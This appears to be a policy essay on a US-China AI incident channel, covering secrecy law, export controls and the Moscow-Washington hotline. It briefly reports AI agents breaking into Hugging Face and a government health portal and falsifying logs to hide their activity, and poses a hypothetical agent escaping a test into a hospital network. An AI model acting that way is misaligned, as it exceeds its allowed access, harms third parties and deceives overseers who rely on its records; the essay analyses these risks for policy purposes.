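# Can AI safety channels between the United States and China work under national security secrecy rules?

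## What an AI safety channel between the two countries would have to do

In September 2026, during a state visit by Xi Jinping to Washington, the United States and China agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. American officials call the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for the technology, and Chinese officials call them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The incident channel would let one government warn the other quickly when an AI system does serious damage or looks likely to. But the details that would make such a warning useful are often ones that each government tries to keep from the other.

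The published terms are very short. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's list of the summit's results, covers the incident channel in one sentence. That sentence does not define an incident, name an office or official on either side, or require anyone to disclose anything. The American fact sheet does not define an incident either, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Officials had not publicly filled these gaps by mid-November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, gave a speech about them on 10 November but did not make clear whether the channel was running, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due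 in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, and Trump returned home and announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The missing definition matters because specialists disagree about which incidents the channel would cover. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks with little supervision.) Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution,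 a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that knocks out a hospital. Earlier in 2026, agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and, by Australia's account, into a government health data portal. A similar break-in at a Chinese ministry would meet Triolo's test but might not do enough damage to meet Chan's. Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP interviewed for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wondered whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. A stolen model would be odd to report over this channel, since the government reporting the theft might well suspect the other government.

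### Four kinds of channel

A channel, in the broad sense, is any standing arrangement that two governments can use to contact each other on a set subject. People tend to call all of them "hotlines," which hides some large differences.

A hotline proper is a direct link between leaders or senior officials, kept ready for crises. Washington and Moscow set up the best-known one in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between the two capitals had taken hours to arrive. A hotline's value is that the people at either end can make decisions on the spot, but they are the wrong people to answer technical questions, such as what a server log shows.

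A notification centre is a permanently staffed office that sends and receives messages in agreed formats. From 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each ran one, and their duty officers exchanged notices of missile launches. The work is deliberately routine. One officer fills in a form, another acknowledges it, and neither has to judge what the launch means for relations between the two countries.

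In a dialogue, officials meet at intervals to compare views, with no emergency under way. One example is the AI Dialogue, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. They held its first session in September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. In a technical exchange, specialists show each other how they do something. Diplomats can open such an exchange, but the specialists have to conduct it. Bessent had one in mind when he said he expected the two sides to trade best practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

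Bessent's description of the incident channel sounds more like a notification centre than the hotline the press has mostly called it. He says either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. Triolo, who has a similar view, thinks this would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps inside existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. But Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that news of any incident affecting nuclear command and control, or similarly important infrastructure, should quickly reach both leaders. If she is right, the two governments need an office for routine notifications, a way to reach their presidents quickly, and a rule for when the office should escalate an incident to them.

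### What the messages would contain

Suppose Chan's hospital case comes true. An American company is testing agents, the agents escape the test environment, and computers go down in a hospital in Chengdu. American officials could share four kinds of information with their Chinese counterparts, which differ greatly in how much they reveal.

The least sensitive message is a bare alert, for example that agents running on an American model are loose in the other country's hospital networks and that the affected machines should be disconnected. The alert reveals little except that something has gone wrong, which is embarrassing but hardly a secret, and the hospitals will find out anyway. It also loses its value faster than any other message. The country under attack can send a similar message to ask whether the agents are the other country's.

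The sender would next have to provide evidence of who or what caused the incident. In this case, that means records of what the agents did, which model they ran on, what task the company had set them and when they departed from it. Chinese officials would want these records badly, because an accident and an attack may look the same from inside the hospital. Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and the affected government would first want to know which it was facing. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, found it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Handing over the evidence is awkward because a company's logs can reveal how it builds and runs its systems. If an American intelligence agency spotted the agents first, the evidence may also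 reveal that the agency was watching a Chinese network. The records could also be wrong, even when the sender is honest. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

The results of dangerous-capability tests are even more sensitive. Developers and some government bodies test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to find out whether a model could, for example, break into a protected network or help someone make a biological weapon. In the Chengdu case, the results would help Chinese officials judge how much further the agents might get, but they would also show the Chinese military how good the best American models are at breaking into computer systems. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has named the spread of cyber and biological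 weapons capabilities to non-state actors as a possible subject for the talks. Officials can discuss that subject in general terms for some time, but eventually someone has to say what the models can do.

Methods for making models safer, such as software that detects when an agent leaves its assigned task and stops it, are the hardest to rank by sensitivity. Sharing such a method would not help the hospital today, but it may do more than any alert to prevent the next incident. Researchers publish a good deal of this work openly, so it can be shared without a government channel. Other methods are close to trade secrets, and some make a model more capable as well as safer. Training an agent to follow instructions reliably is a safety measure, but it also makes the agent more useful to customers and armies. The order from alert to method is therefore only rough. A published monitoring technique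 is far less sensitive than an unpublished test result, while the exact way a company contains its strongest model may be what it is least willing to share.

### Secrecy, export controls and racing

Three obstacles stand between an official who knows something and a counterpart who needs to hear it.

Under both countries' secrecy laws, only people with clearance may see classified information, which is information the government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. An official can't decide alone, during a crisis, to share it with a rival power. What an AI company knows about its own runaway agents will probably start out unclassified, which would make AI warnings easier to share than warnings about missiles. This advantage may shrink once intelligence agencies join the investigation and mix their own findings with the company's.

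Export controls are rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. For a safety channel, the controls on knowledge matter more than the better-known controls on chips. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, two days before the Shenzhen meeting opened. An engineer who explains over a video call how a safeguard works may have exported technical knowledge, even though nothing was shipped. Export controls therefore pose the greatest risk to technical exchanges and little risk to bare alerts.

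Competition over AI would also discourage candour, even if the law allowed it. Each government wants the lead and suspects that anything it reveals will help the other to take it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that China is behind but close enough to believe that it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government that thinks this way has a motive to keep quiet about its own accidents and test results, because they would show its rival where it is weak or strong.

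Competition also gives the two countries some reasons to talk. Chan suggested that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks. McGuire thought the dialogue could still serve as a confidence-building measure, a limited step that lowers the risk of misreading without restricting the technology. A country that fears being blamed for an attack it did not order has a selfish reason to send the alert and some of the evidence. Its reason to share test results and methods is much weaker, because the disadvantage to the sender is immediate and the benefit comes slowly.

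### Five questions for any channel

The same five questions apply to a nuclear hotline, a military phone line and an AI incident channel:

1. Could officials lawfully send the message?
2. Did they send it in time to be of use?
3. Did anyone on the other side answer?
4. Did the other side believe it?
5. Did the channel outlast a political break between the two governments?

A channel can do well on one of these questions and badly on the others. In the Chengdu case, American officials could very likely send a bare alert without breaking any law. But even with a fast link between the capitals, they might send it three days late, because they can't pass on what the company hasn't told them. Triolo argued that each country would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then could the two agree on a threshold for telling each other.

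A duty officer in Beijing may acknowledge the alert within a minute, but the officer's superiors may still conclude that the "accident" is a cover story. To change their minds, the Americans would have to show evidence. Officials usually make secret material releasable by preparing a sanitised version without the sources, methods and technical details, which are the parts a suspicious reader would want to check. The more they remove to make the message lawful to send, the more the Chinese side has to take on trust. Sanitising also takes time, so the message may be late by the time it can lawfully be sent.

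A political crisis, such as one over Taiwan, could also close a channel that otherwise works well. The AI Dialogue is particularly exposed because it is tied to the trade talks. He and Bessent lead it because they lead those talks, and the Chinese commerce ministry describes it as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. In November China extended its suspension of one set of tariffs on American goods by only two months. If the trade talks collapse, the two men would have to keep speaking about AI alone, unless the incident channel has its own staff and standing by then. Triolo thought that an incident channel could stay useful through periods of high tension, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Each government would need some assurance that the other won't publish its admissions or use them against it in a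 later dispute.

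## What American and Chinese law lets officials and companies tell the other side

In the Chengdu case, engineers at the American company would probably be the first to notice the escape, and their knowledge would start out unclassified. An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, might learn the same thing an hour later by monitoring network traffic in Sichuan, and her report would very likely be Top Secret. What Washington may tell Beijing therefore depends a good deal on who learned the information and how, as well as on its subject.

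### Classification and who can lift it

American classification rests mainly on a presidential order. The current rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), and they still applied in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). (ISOO, the Information Security Oversight Office, supervises the classification system.)

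Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority can classify information for the first time. They must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. Information is Confidential if disclosure would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The information must also fall into one of eight categories. Those most likely to cover an AI incident are intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, science and technology relating to national security, and the weaknesses or capabilities of systems that matter to national security. Finally, the government must own, produce or control the information, which is normally not the case for a company's own logs.

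This last protection may be getting weaker. In June 2026 Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Once military planners use the model that escaped in Chengdu, a flaw in it is also a flaw in a military system, and an official could reasonably classify the government's analysis of that flaw.

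Officials may not classify something just to hide a mistake or save an agency from embarrassment, so the bare alert is not a secret, even if it is humiliating. An official who wants to withhold it could still argue that disclosure would harm foreign relations, and a duty officer is unlikely to overrule him in the middle of the night.

American officials must presume that releasing information a foreign government gave them in confidence would damage national security. This should reassure Beijing a little, since its admissions would get some protection from publication. But it could also prevent an American duty officer from simply forwarding a Chinese warning to a hospital, because nobody there has clearance. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing beforehand that alerts are not confidential.

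Giving classified information to another government requires a separate decision, called foreign disclosure. The agency that produced the information normally has to consent. For military information, a committee chaired by the Defense Department sets the policy on what each country may receive. Anyone proposing a release has to show that it serves American policy, that the recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States would, and that the United States will get something worth at least as much in return. China seems unlikely to pass the test on protecting information, so a release would need an exception. For intelligence, the Director of National Intelligence sets the rules, and specialist disclosure officers in each agency apply them.

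American agencies do warn hostile governments despite secrecy rules. Since 2015, a directive from the Director of National Intelligence has required them to warn the intended victims when they learn of a specific threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. American officials warned Iran before the Islamic State bombed a crowd in Kerman in January 2024, and they warned Russia before gunmen attacked a Moscow concert hall that March. Three days before the Moscow attack, Vladimir Putin dismissed the public American warnings as blackmail, which shows that a lawful and timely warning can still be disbelieved. The duty to warn covers intentional harm, which a runaway agent may not involve, so officials in the Chengdu case could follow these precedents but could not count on the directive applying.

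Executive Order 13526 also lets an agency head release classified information to people without clearance in an emergency, to counter an imminent threat to life, provided the release is as narrow as possible. This clause seems better suited to police officers and doctors than to the Chinese state, and agency heads would probably be reluctant to be the first to use it with Beijing.

The president can disclose most secrets without following these procedures. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced the president's authority over classified information to his role as commander in chief. In May 2017, Trump told Russia's foreign minister in the Oval Office about an Islamic State plot, using intelligence from an ally. Critics called this reckless, but few claimed it was illegal.

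For most classified information, the law delays release, though a president can end the delay. Otherwise, the length of the delay depends on whether a senior official is pushing for release. The panel that hears declassification appeals had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, and ISOO attributed over half of them to agencies that had missed their own deadlines. Many of these cases are requests from the public for once-secret records, so they are poor evidence of how agencies behave in an emergency, but they do suggest that agencies put off requests for release when they can.

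### Nuclear secrets and the Energy Department's tests

Congress set separate rules for nuclear weapon design in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Under the Act, information about how to design, make or use atomic weapons is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it, so lawyers call it "born secret". Congress banned the exchange of Restricted Data with other countries, with narrow exceptions mainly for allies.

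A president has less freedom to disclose Restricted Data. The Energy Department can declassify it, but needs the Defense Department's agreement if the data mainly concern the military use of weapons. The president's formal role in that procedure is to settle disagreements between the two departments. Lawyers dispute whether he could ignore the statute on his own constitutional authority. He could surely tell Xi that a model had given dangerous nuclear advice, since that statement contains no design information. Handing over the advice, or the questions that produced it, would be much harder to defend.

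The Act may apply to AI models themselves. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, suggests that if a developer can stop a model from giving out nuclear secrets, perhaps only the model's outputs are born secret and not the model. Developers can filter a model that runs on their own servers, but filtering is extremely difficult for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run.

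Chinese companies have released many open-weight models, which creates a difficult case for the AI Dialogue. If American scientists found that one of these models gave out correct weapon designs, they would want to tell the developer which answers to block. But doing so would confirm which answers were correct, and that confirmation could itself be Restricted Data.

The Energy Department has already had to solve a similar problem with an American company. In April 2024, specialists from its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

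After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about reactors or medicine. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that sorts harmful conversations from harmless ones. To check it without exposing nuclear secrets or customers' conversations, Anthropic made up several hundred test prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA for review. By the company's account, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. In real use, it flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East.

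Anthropic described the gap between a security agency and a private company as the hardest part of the work, more than the engineering. Although both parties were American, they needed a year of tests and a specially written list. The arrangement was also politically fragile. By March 2026, Trump had told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology after a dispute with the Pentagon, and Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, raised the possibility that this could affect the nuclear work.

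### The secret threshold in the June 2026 order

Cyber capability matters more than nuclear knowledge in the Chengdu case, and the US government's tests of it are also secret. The current system dates from 2 June 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The process also sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials, and the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

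Under the executive order, a developer can volunteer to have a model assessed. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that an earlier draft set a 90-day period and that, according to people in the industry, many companies wanted a shorter one. This section of the order cannot be used to create compulsory licences or permits for new models.

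The White House finished its detailed framework for testing AI models by early August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the test results or say who took part. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still found no public definition of a covered frontier model.

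American officials can't tell Beijing the cyber capability threshold while it is classified. This rules out what might have been the simplest trigger for the incident channel, a promise to report any escape by a model above an agreed threshold, because Chinese negotiators would immediately ask what the threshold was. The two sides could instead agree to report certain incidents, such as an agent entering a hospital's or power company's network without permission, whatever the model's capabilities.

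The secrecy also limits the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects. Trump told Bessent's department and others to build the framework, so Bessent shares responsibility for a testing scheme whose central standard he may not describe to the Chinese.

Trump's order makes the benchmarking process classified, but it does not require the whole framework to be kept from the public. The White House doesn't plan to release the framework's details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Its author thinks there is a case for withholding them, because early knowledge of what a model can do has strategic value for both attack and defence.

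De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that for decades American export rules have published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its methods of assessment classified. She proposes doing the same for AI by publishing the kinds of automated cyber capability that trigger a review. The analogy is imperfect, because a key length is a plain fact about a product, while a cyber score may reveal which attacks the NSA finds hard. But a rough public description need not include the test questions or the scores. If the White House published one, Bessent could immediately use it in Beijing.

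Publication would also make the NSA's judgments easier to believe. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, without any outside check, and proposes that independent research centres assess the standard. An American company might accept an unexplained NSA verdict on its model, but a Chinese official has good reason to wonder whether an American spy agency is exaggerating or playing down what American models can do.

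CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could be an easier source of shareable results, although its authority is weak. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI giving it access to major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency. Results obtained under them may be unclassified but still belong partly to the companies.

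### When a conversation counts as an export

Export controls apply to ordinary companies and to unclassified knowledge. The Commerce Department administers the main set, the Export Administration Regulations, which cover conversations inside the United States as well as calls abroad. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. Under these rules, an engineer in San Francisco who explains a controlled design to a Chinese colleague has exported it to China, unless the colleague is a permanent resident or has protected status, for example as a refugee.

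Not every export needs a licence, though people who worry about the channel sometimes assume it does. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing or using a product, so a warning like "Our agents are in your hospital's network" is not technology. Much technical know-how is also not on the detailed control lists, and a company can usually send it to China without a licence unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted.

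What American companies can legally say therefore depends partly on who represents China in the channel. A company might be free to explain a monitoring tool to a civilian institute but need a licence to explain it to military intelligence. If Beijing staffs the channel with intelligence officers, American companies' lawyers will advise them to say very little.

Published information is almost entirely outside the regulations. If a company has put a safety method on an open website or presented it at a conference anyone could attend, it can generally discuss that material with the Chinese government too. Publishing a method is therefore often the easiest lawful way to share it with Beijing. Basic and applied research is treated similarly if the scientists intend to publish it and it carries no secrecy restrictions. Anthropic planned to share its approach to the nuclear classifier with the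 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but giving information only to members of such a group would not count as publishing it.

Commerce's regulations control some technical knowledge about hacking tools, which might include an agent's route into a hospital's network. But the relevant controls do not apply when someone shares information about a flaw or an incident with the people responsible for fixing it. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls, agreed to this exception in 2017, after security researchers complained that the controls would stop them from warning victims. Sharing the information with a Chinese response team repairing the hospital's network seems to fit the exception well.

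When a company does need a licence, the agencies have up to 90 days to decide or send the dispute to the president, which is far too slow for dealing with an escaped AI agent. Commerce can also impose new restrictions at short notice. In June 2026 it issued an order that De Mooy says shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. Lawyers who remember that order and know that criminal violations can bring up to 20 years in prison will hesitate even over a message that probably needs no licence.

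The export regulations include an exception for government agencies carrying out authorised programmes with foreign governments. If the Commerce Department agrees that the exception applies, a company may be able to avoid much of the licensing problem, including the delay, by telling the US government, which would then tell the Chinese government. The two governments would do well to settle this before the first incident.

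### Chinese secrecy, data and espionage law

Chinese officials work under broader secrecy rules. The revised State Secrets Law, in effect since May 2024, covers economic and social development, science and technology, and criminal investigations, as well as defence and diplomacy. Like the American system, it has three levels of secrecy, and authorised officials decide what belongs in each. A Chinese body that wants to give a state secret to a foreign party must follow the state's approval procedures.

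The 2024 revision also brought "work secrets" into the law. These are matters that officials create or learn on the job that are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked, and nobody has to show damage to national security. News that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of an AI agent would have adverse effects for someone, so an official who passed it to Washington without approval would be taking a personal risk. American officials also withhold unclassified material, but Chinese law gives the practice a firmer legal basis.

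Chinese law puts further limits on companies. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, no person or organisation in China may give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. The ban doesn't cover every foreign government office. It might not apply to Bessent's Treasury staff when they work on the incident channel, but it clearly applies to the FBI, which would probably investigate a break-in at an American hospital. A separate Chinese law of 2018 requires approval before anyone in China gives a foreign country evidence for a criminal case. Companies also need a security review before they export "important data", a category that regulators define sector by sector. The rules set a standard period of 45 working days for the review, starting when the regulator accepts the application.

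China's Counter-Espionage Law of 2023 makes engineers even warier. It widened the definition of espionage to include illegally providing documents and data that relate to "national security and interests", even when these are not state secrets. The law does not define the limits of those interests. A researcher in Hangzhou who emails an American laboratory about a shared safety problem is very unlikely to end up in court, but she can't be sure, and her employer may not want to take the risk.

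China's rules on software flaws are the most directly relevant to an escaped agent, since agents often get into networks through such flaws. The industry ministry and two other agencies issued them in 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the ministry within two days. People who find flaws in other companies' products may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. This ban appears among the rules for people who look for and publicise flaws, so a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover an AI laboratory whose agent finds a flaw by accident, though few laboratories would want to test that argument.

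Chinese companies learned from a 2021 case to tell Beijing first about software flaws. Late that year, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, free software that companies everywhere used. Alibaba told the American foundation that maintains Log4j, which was right for users worldwide and allowed under China's new rules on reporting software flaws. But it did not promptly tell China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which suspended it from an information-sharing partnership for six months.

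The same strictness should help Chinese officials learn of an incident early. Besides the rule on flaws, regulations from 2025 require network operators to report serious incidents within hours. Trump's June order relies on volunteers and creates no duty to report an escaped agent. Beijing may well hear about an accident at a Chinese company sooner than Washington would hear about one at an American company. But China is likely to be slower to share the news abroad.

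### An agent in a foreign hospital

We can apply these rules to the Chengdu case and to the reverse case, in which a laboratory in Hangzhou discovers that its agent has got into a hospital in Ohio.

American secrecy and export laws don't stop the American company from phoning the hospital in Chengdu, but its lawyers might delay the call. In the June order, Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use agents to obtain data unlawfully. The main computer crime statute generally requires intent, so an accident probably isn't a crime. Still, the lawyers will want to know what the agent did and who approved the test before anyone admits anything to a foreign hospital, and that may take several days.

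The Hangzhou laboratory could probably send an equally plain warning to Ohio, though it would be safer to ask its ministry first. If the agent came in through an unpublished flaw, the laboratory might be able to tell the hospital to disconnect its machines but not why they were vulnerable. It could give the details to the software's maker, which could then tell the hospital. This would work tolerably well if the maker were American and responded promptly, even at the weekend.

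Evidence is harder for both sides to share. The American company can release its own logs once it removes any controlled technology, but releasing an NSA intercept that confirms its account requires the consent of the agency or the president. The Chinese laboratory may need approval to send its logs abroad, depending on the data they contain, and always needs it if the FBI asks for them. The two governments have a treaty for exchanging evidence in criminal cases, but prosecutors designed that process for trials, not for stopping an attack in progress.

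Both companies could publish their own tests of the model, as American developers regularly do for new releases. The American company couldn't include anything classified that the NSA had told it about the model. Either side can share published safety methods, but unpublished ones may need a licence. Under both Chinese and American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export. The table sets out the likely position under each system.

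| Message and sender | Free to send | Needs permission, and from whom | Barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, American | The company's own knowledge of the accident | Intelligence findings: the agency that produced them, or the president | Nothing outright |
| Alert, Chinese | Probably a plain warning from the company | Officials' knowledge: their superiors or the secrecy authorities | Details of an unpublished flaw, except to the product's maker |
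| Evidence, American | Company logs without controlled technology | Controlled technology: Commerce. Intelligence: the agency that produced it, or the president | Company trade secrets in government hands, without consent or other legal authority |
| Evidence, Chinese | Some company logs, if no data or secrecy rule applies | Data for foreign police or courts: the competent Chinese authorities. Important data: the internet regulator | State secrets without approval |
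| Test results, American | Results the company has published | Classified cyber results: the NSA, or the president | Nuclear weapon design data, outside narrow statutory exceptions |
| Test results, Chinese | Results the company has published | Results from state or military work: the responsible state body | State secrets without approval |
| Safety methods, American | Published methods, and many unlisted ones | Controlled methods: Commerce | Classified methods without a disclosure decision |
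| Safety methods, Chinese | Published methods | Controlled methods: the commerce ministry | Technologies on China's list of prohibited exports |

A president's power to release information is also limited when it contains company secrets. Trump can declassify an NSA report, but the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets unless the law authorises it. The June order also promises confidentiality and intellectual property protection to developers who give the government access to their models. An official who has a company's logs may therefore need the company's consent before sending the useful pages to Beijing.

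The US government can put a lot of pressure on a company, as Anthropic's nineteen days showed. But a company that expects its logs to reach a Chinese ministry may give Washington less the next time, which a voluntary scheme allows. Beijing has less trouble getting data because Chinese law obliges companies to hand it over when security agencies lawfully demand it. If Xi approved the release, Chinese evidence could conceivably arrive sooner than American evidence.

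The US government could ask the big developers to agree now, by contract, which records it may pass on after an accident and how quickly. Congress could also set these terms by law. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that De Mooy describes, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. She doesn't mention any provision for notifying the country where the incident happened.

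## The Moscow-Washington hotline and the nuclear notification centres

On 26 October 1962, with Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and American warships blockading the island, Nikita Khrushchev sent John F. Kennedy a settlement offer of about 3,000 words. The Americans took around twelve hours to receive, decode, translate and interpret it, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*. A harsher letter arrived the next morning, before Kennedy had an answer ready. He replied to the first letter and ignored the second, and Khrushchev soon agreed to remove the missiles. He announced this over Radio Moscow, according to DW's *Ukraine war*. A broadcast would reach Washington faster than a diplomatic telegram.

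Both governments had already suggested a direct link between their capitals, but only as part of sweeping disarmament plans that had little chance of adoption. Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), which reprints the hotline agreement with an official American history, notes that Moscow's proposal was inseparable from the rest of its programme. In December 1962 the Americans suggested taking such measures one at a time, and negotiators in Geneva signed the agreement on 20 June 1963. The AI Dialogue is still tied to trade negotiations, and the hotline's negotiators had to remove a similar tie to disarmament before they could make progress.

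The hotline agreement reserves the link for "use in time of emergency" but does not define an emergency. The Americans had argued that there was no need to list every use in advance. This was workable because a president or premier would decide each time whether to write. A duty officer does not have that freedom, so the lack of a definition of an AI incident matters more if the new channel is to be a notification centre, as Bessent's description suggests.

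The hotline began as a link between teleprinters, machines that type out messages sent by wire, not as the red telephone shown in films. The two governments rejected a voice link because they thought spontaneous talk could lead to misunderstandings, wrong translations and unwise remarks (Rijmenants, 2009). Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and the receiving side translated. Each leader therefore controlled his exact words, and the recipient's experts had time to study them. Each country needed machines that could print the other's alphabet, so they exchanged four sets, with spare parts for a year.

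The hotline opened on 30 August 1963. Messages travelled by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup in case the cable failed, as it did when a Finnish farmer cut it with a bulldozer. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* quotes a New York Times report that the American operators could not understand the first Russian test message. Staff tested both routes daily, so they were likely to find a fault before the next crisis. The two governments later added satellites and fax machines, and since 2008 the hotline has run on secure email.

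### A cipher that gave nothing away

The hotline needed the same encryption equipment at both ends. Neither government would give the other one of its own cipher machines, because a machine can reveal a good deal about how its designers protect their other secrets. They settled on a Norwegian machine called the ETCRRM, which a company in Oslo had developed around 1953 for the Norwegian armed forces and NATO, according to Crypto Museum's *ETCRRM*. The company belonged to the American firm ITT, and the United States supplied the machines and charged Moscow for them. The Soviet Union could still accept them because the secrecy came from the paper tapes that ran through the machine.

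A teleprinter represents each character as a row of five positions on a paper tape, where 1 stands for a hole and 0 for no hole. The letter A is 11000. The operator also feeds in a second tape, the key, with random holes. The machine compares the two rows and sends a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match. If the row on the key tape is 01101, the machine sends 10101. The receiver makes the same comparison with an identical key tape and gets 11000 back.

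An eavesdropper who picks up 10101 learns nothing about the letter, because the 32 possible rows of key are equally likely and each would turn 10101 into a different character. The operators must never reuse a stretch of tape, which is why people call it a one-time tape. Soviet officials had already seen the danger of reusing a key. In the 1940s they issued duplicate pages of a similar paper key, which helped American codebreakers read some of their spies' messages.

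None of this revealed either side's codes to the other. The American engineer Gilbert Vernam had invented the method in 1917, and in 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof that nobody can break it if the key is random, secret and used once. A Soviet engineer who took the machine apart would have found a device for comparing holes. The tapes revealed nothing either, because a truly random row gives no information about any other row, let alone about the keys an embassy or a submarine uses. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and sent copies through the embassies, so a badly made tape would have exposed only the messages of the government that made it.

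The arrangement worked well enough that the two governments kept it when they modernised the link in 1971. Under the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, the Americans again chose the encoding machines and sold them to Moscow. An AI channel would be easier to equip, since good encryption methods are now public. But encryption only keeps outsiders from reading a message. If an American company's logs contain details of how it contains its agents, the Chinese officials who receive them could still read those details.

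### The wars of 1967 and 1973

Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that he wanted to end the fighting and asked him to do the same. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, so Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had it hurriedly connected to the White House. The American operators asked their Soviet colleagues how to address Kosygin, and Johnson's first reply was addressed to "Comrade Kosygin". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, later learned that the Soviet side had wondered whether Johnson was joking.

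Kosygin and Johnson exchanged 20 messages during the war, three of them about the USS Liberty. Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the American ship off the Sinai coast on 8 June and killed 34 of its crew. Johnson told Kosygin that Israel had apparently attacked by mistake, and that American planes were flying to the area only to investigate. He called the Liberty an "auxiliary ship". In fact it was collecting intelligence for the NSA, but Kosygin did not need to know that to understand why the planes were there.

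Johnson's message is close to what American officials would want to send in the Chengdu case. He admitted that something had gone wrong, explained what the other side was about to see, and left out what was secret. The official history reprinted by Aerospace Corporation credits the hotline with preventing a possible misunderstanding of American fleet movements. We can't know what the Soviet commanders would have done without it. Soviet ships were following the American fleet and could see the planes, so Kosygin could soon check what Johnson had told him.

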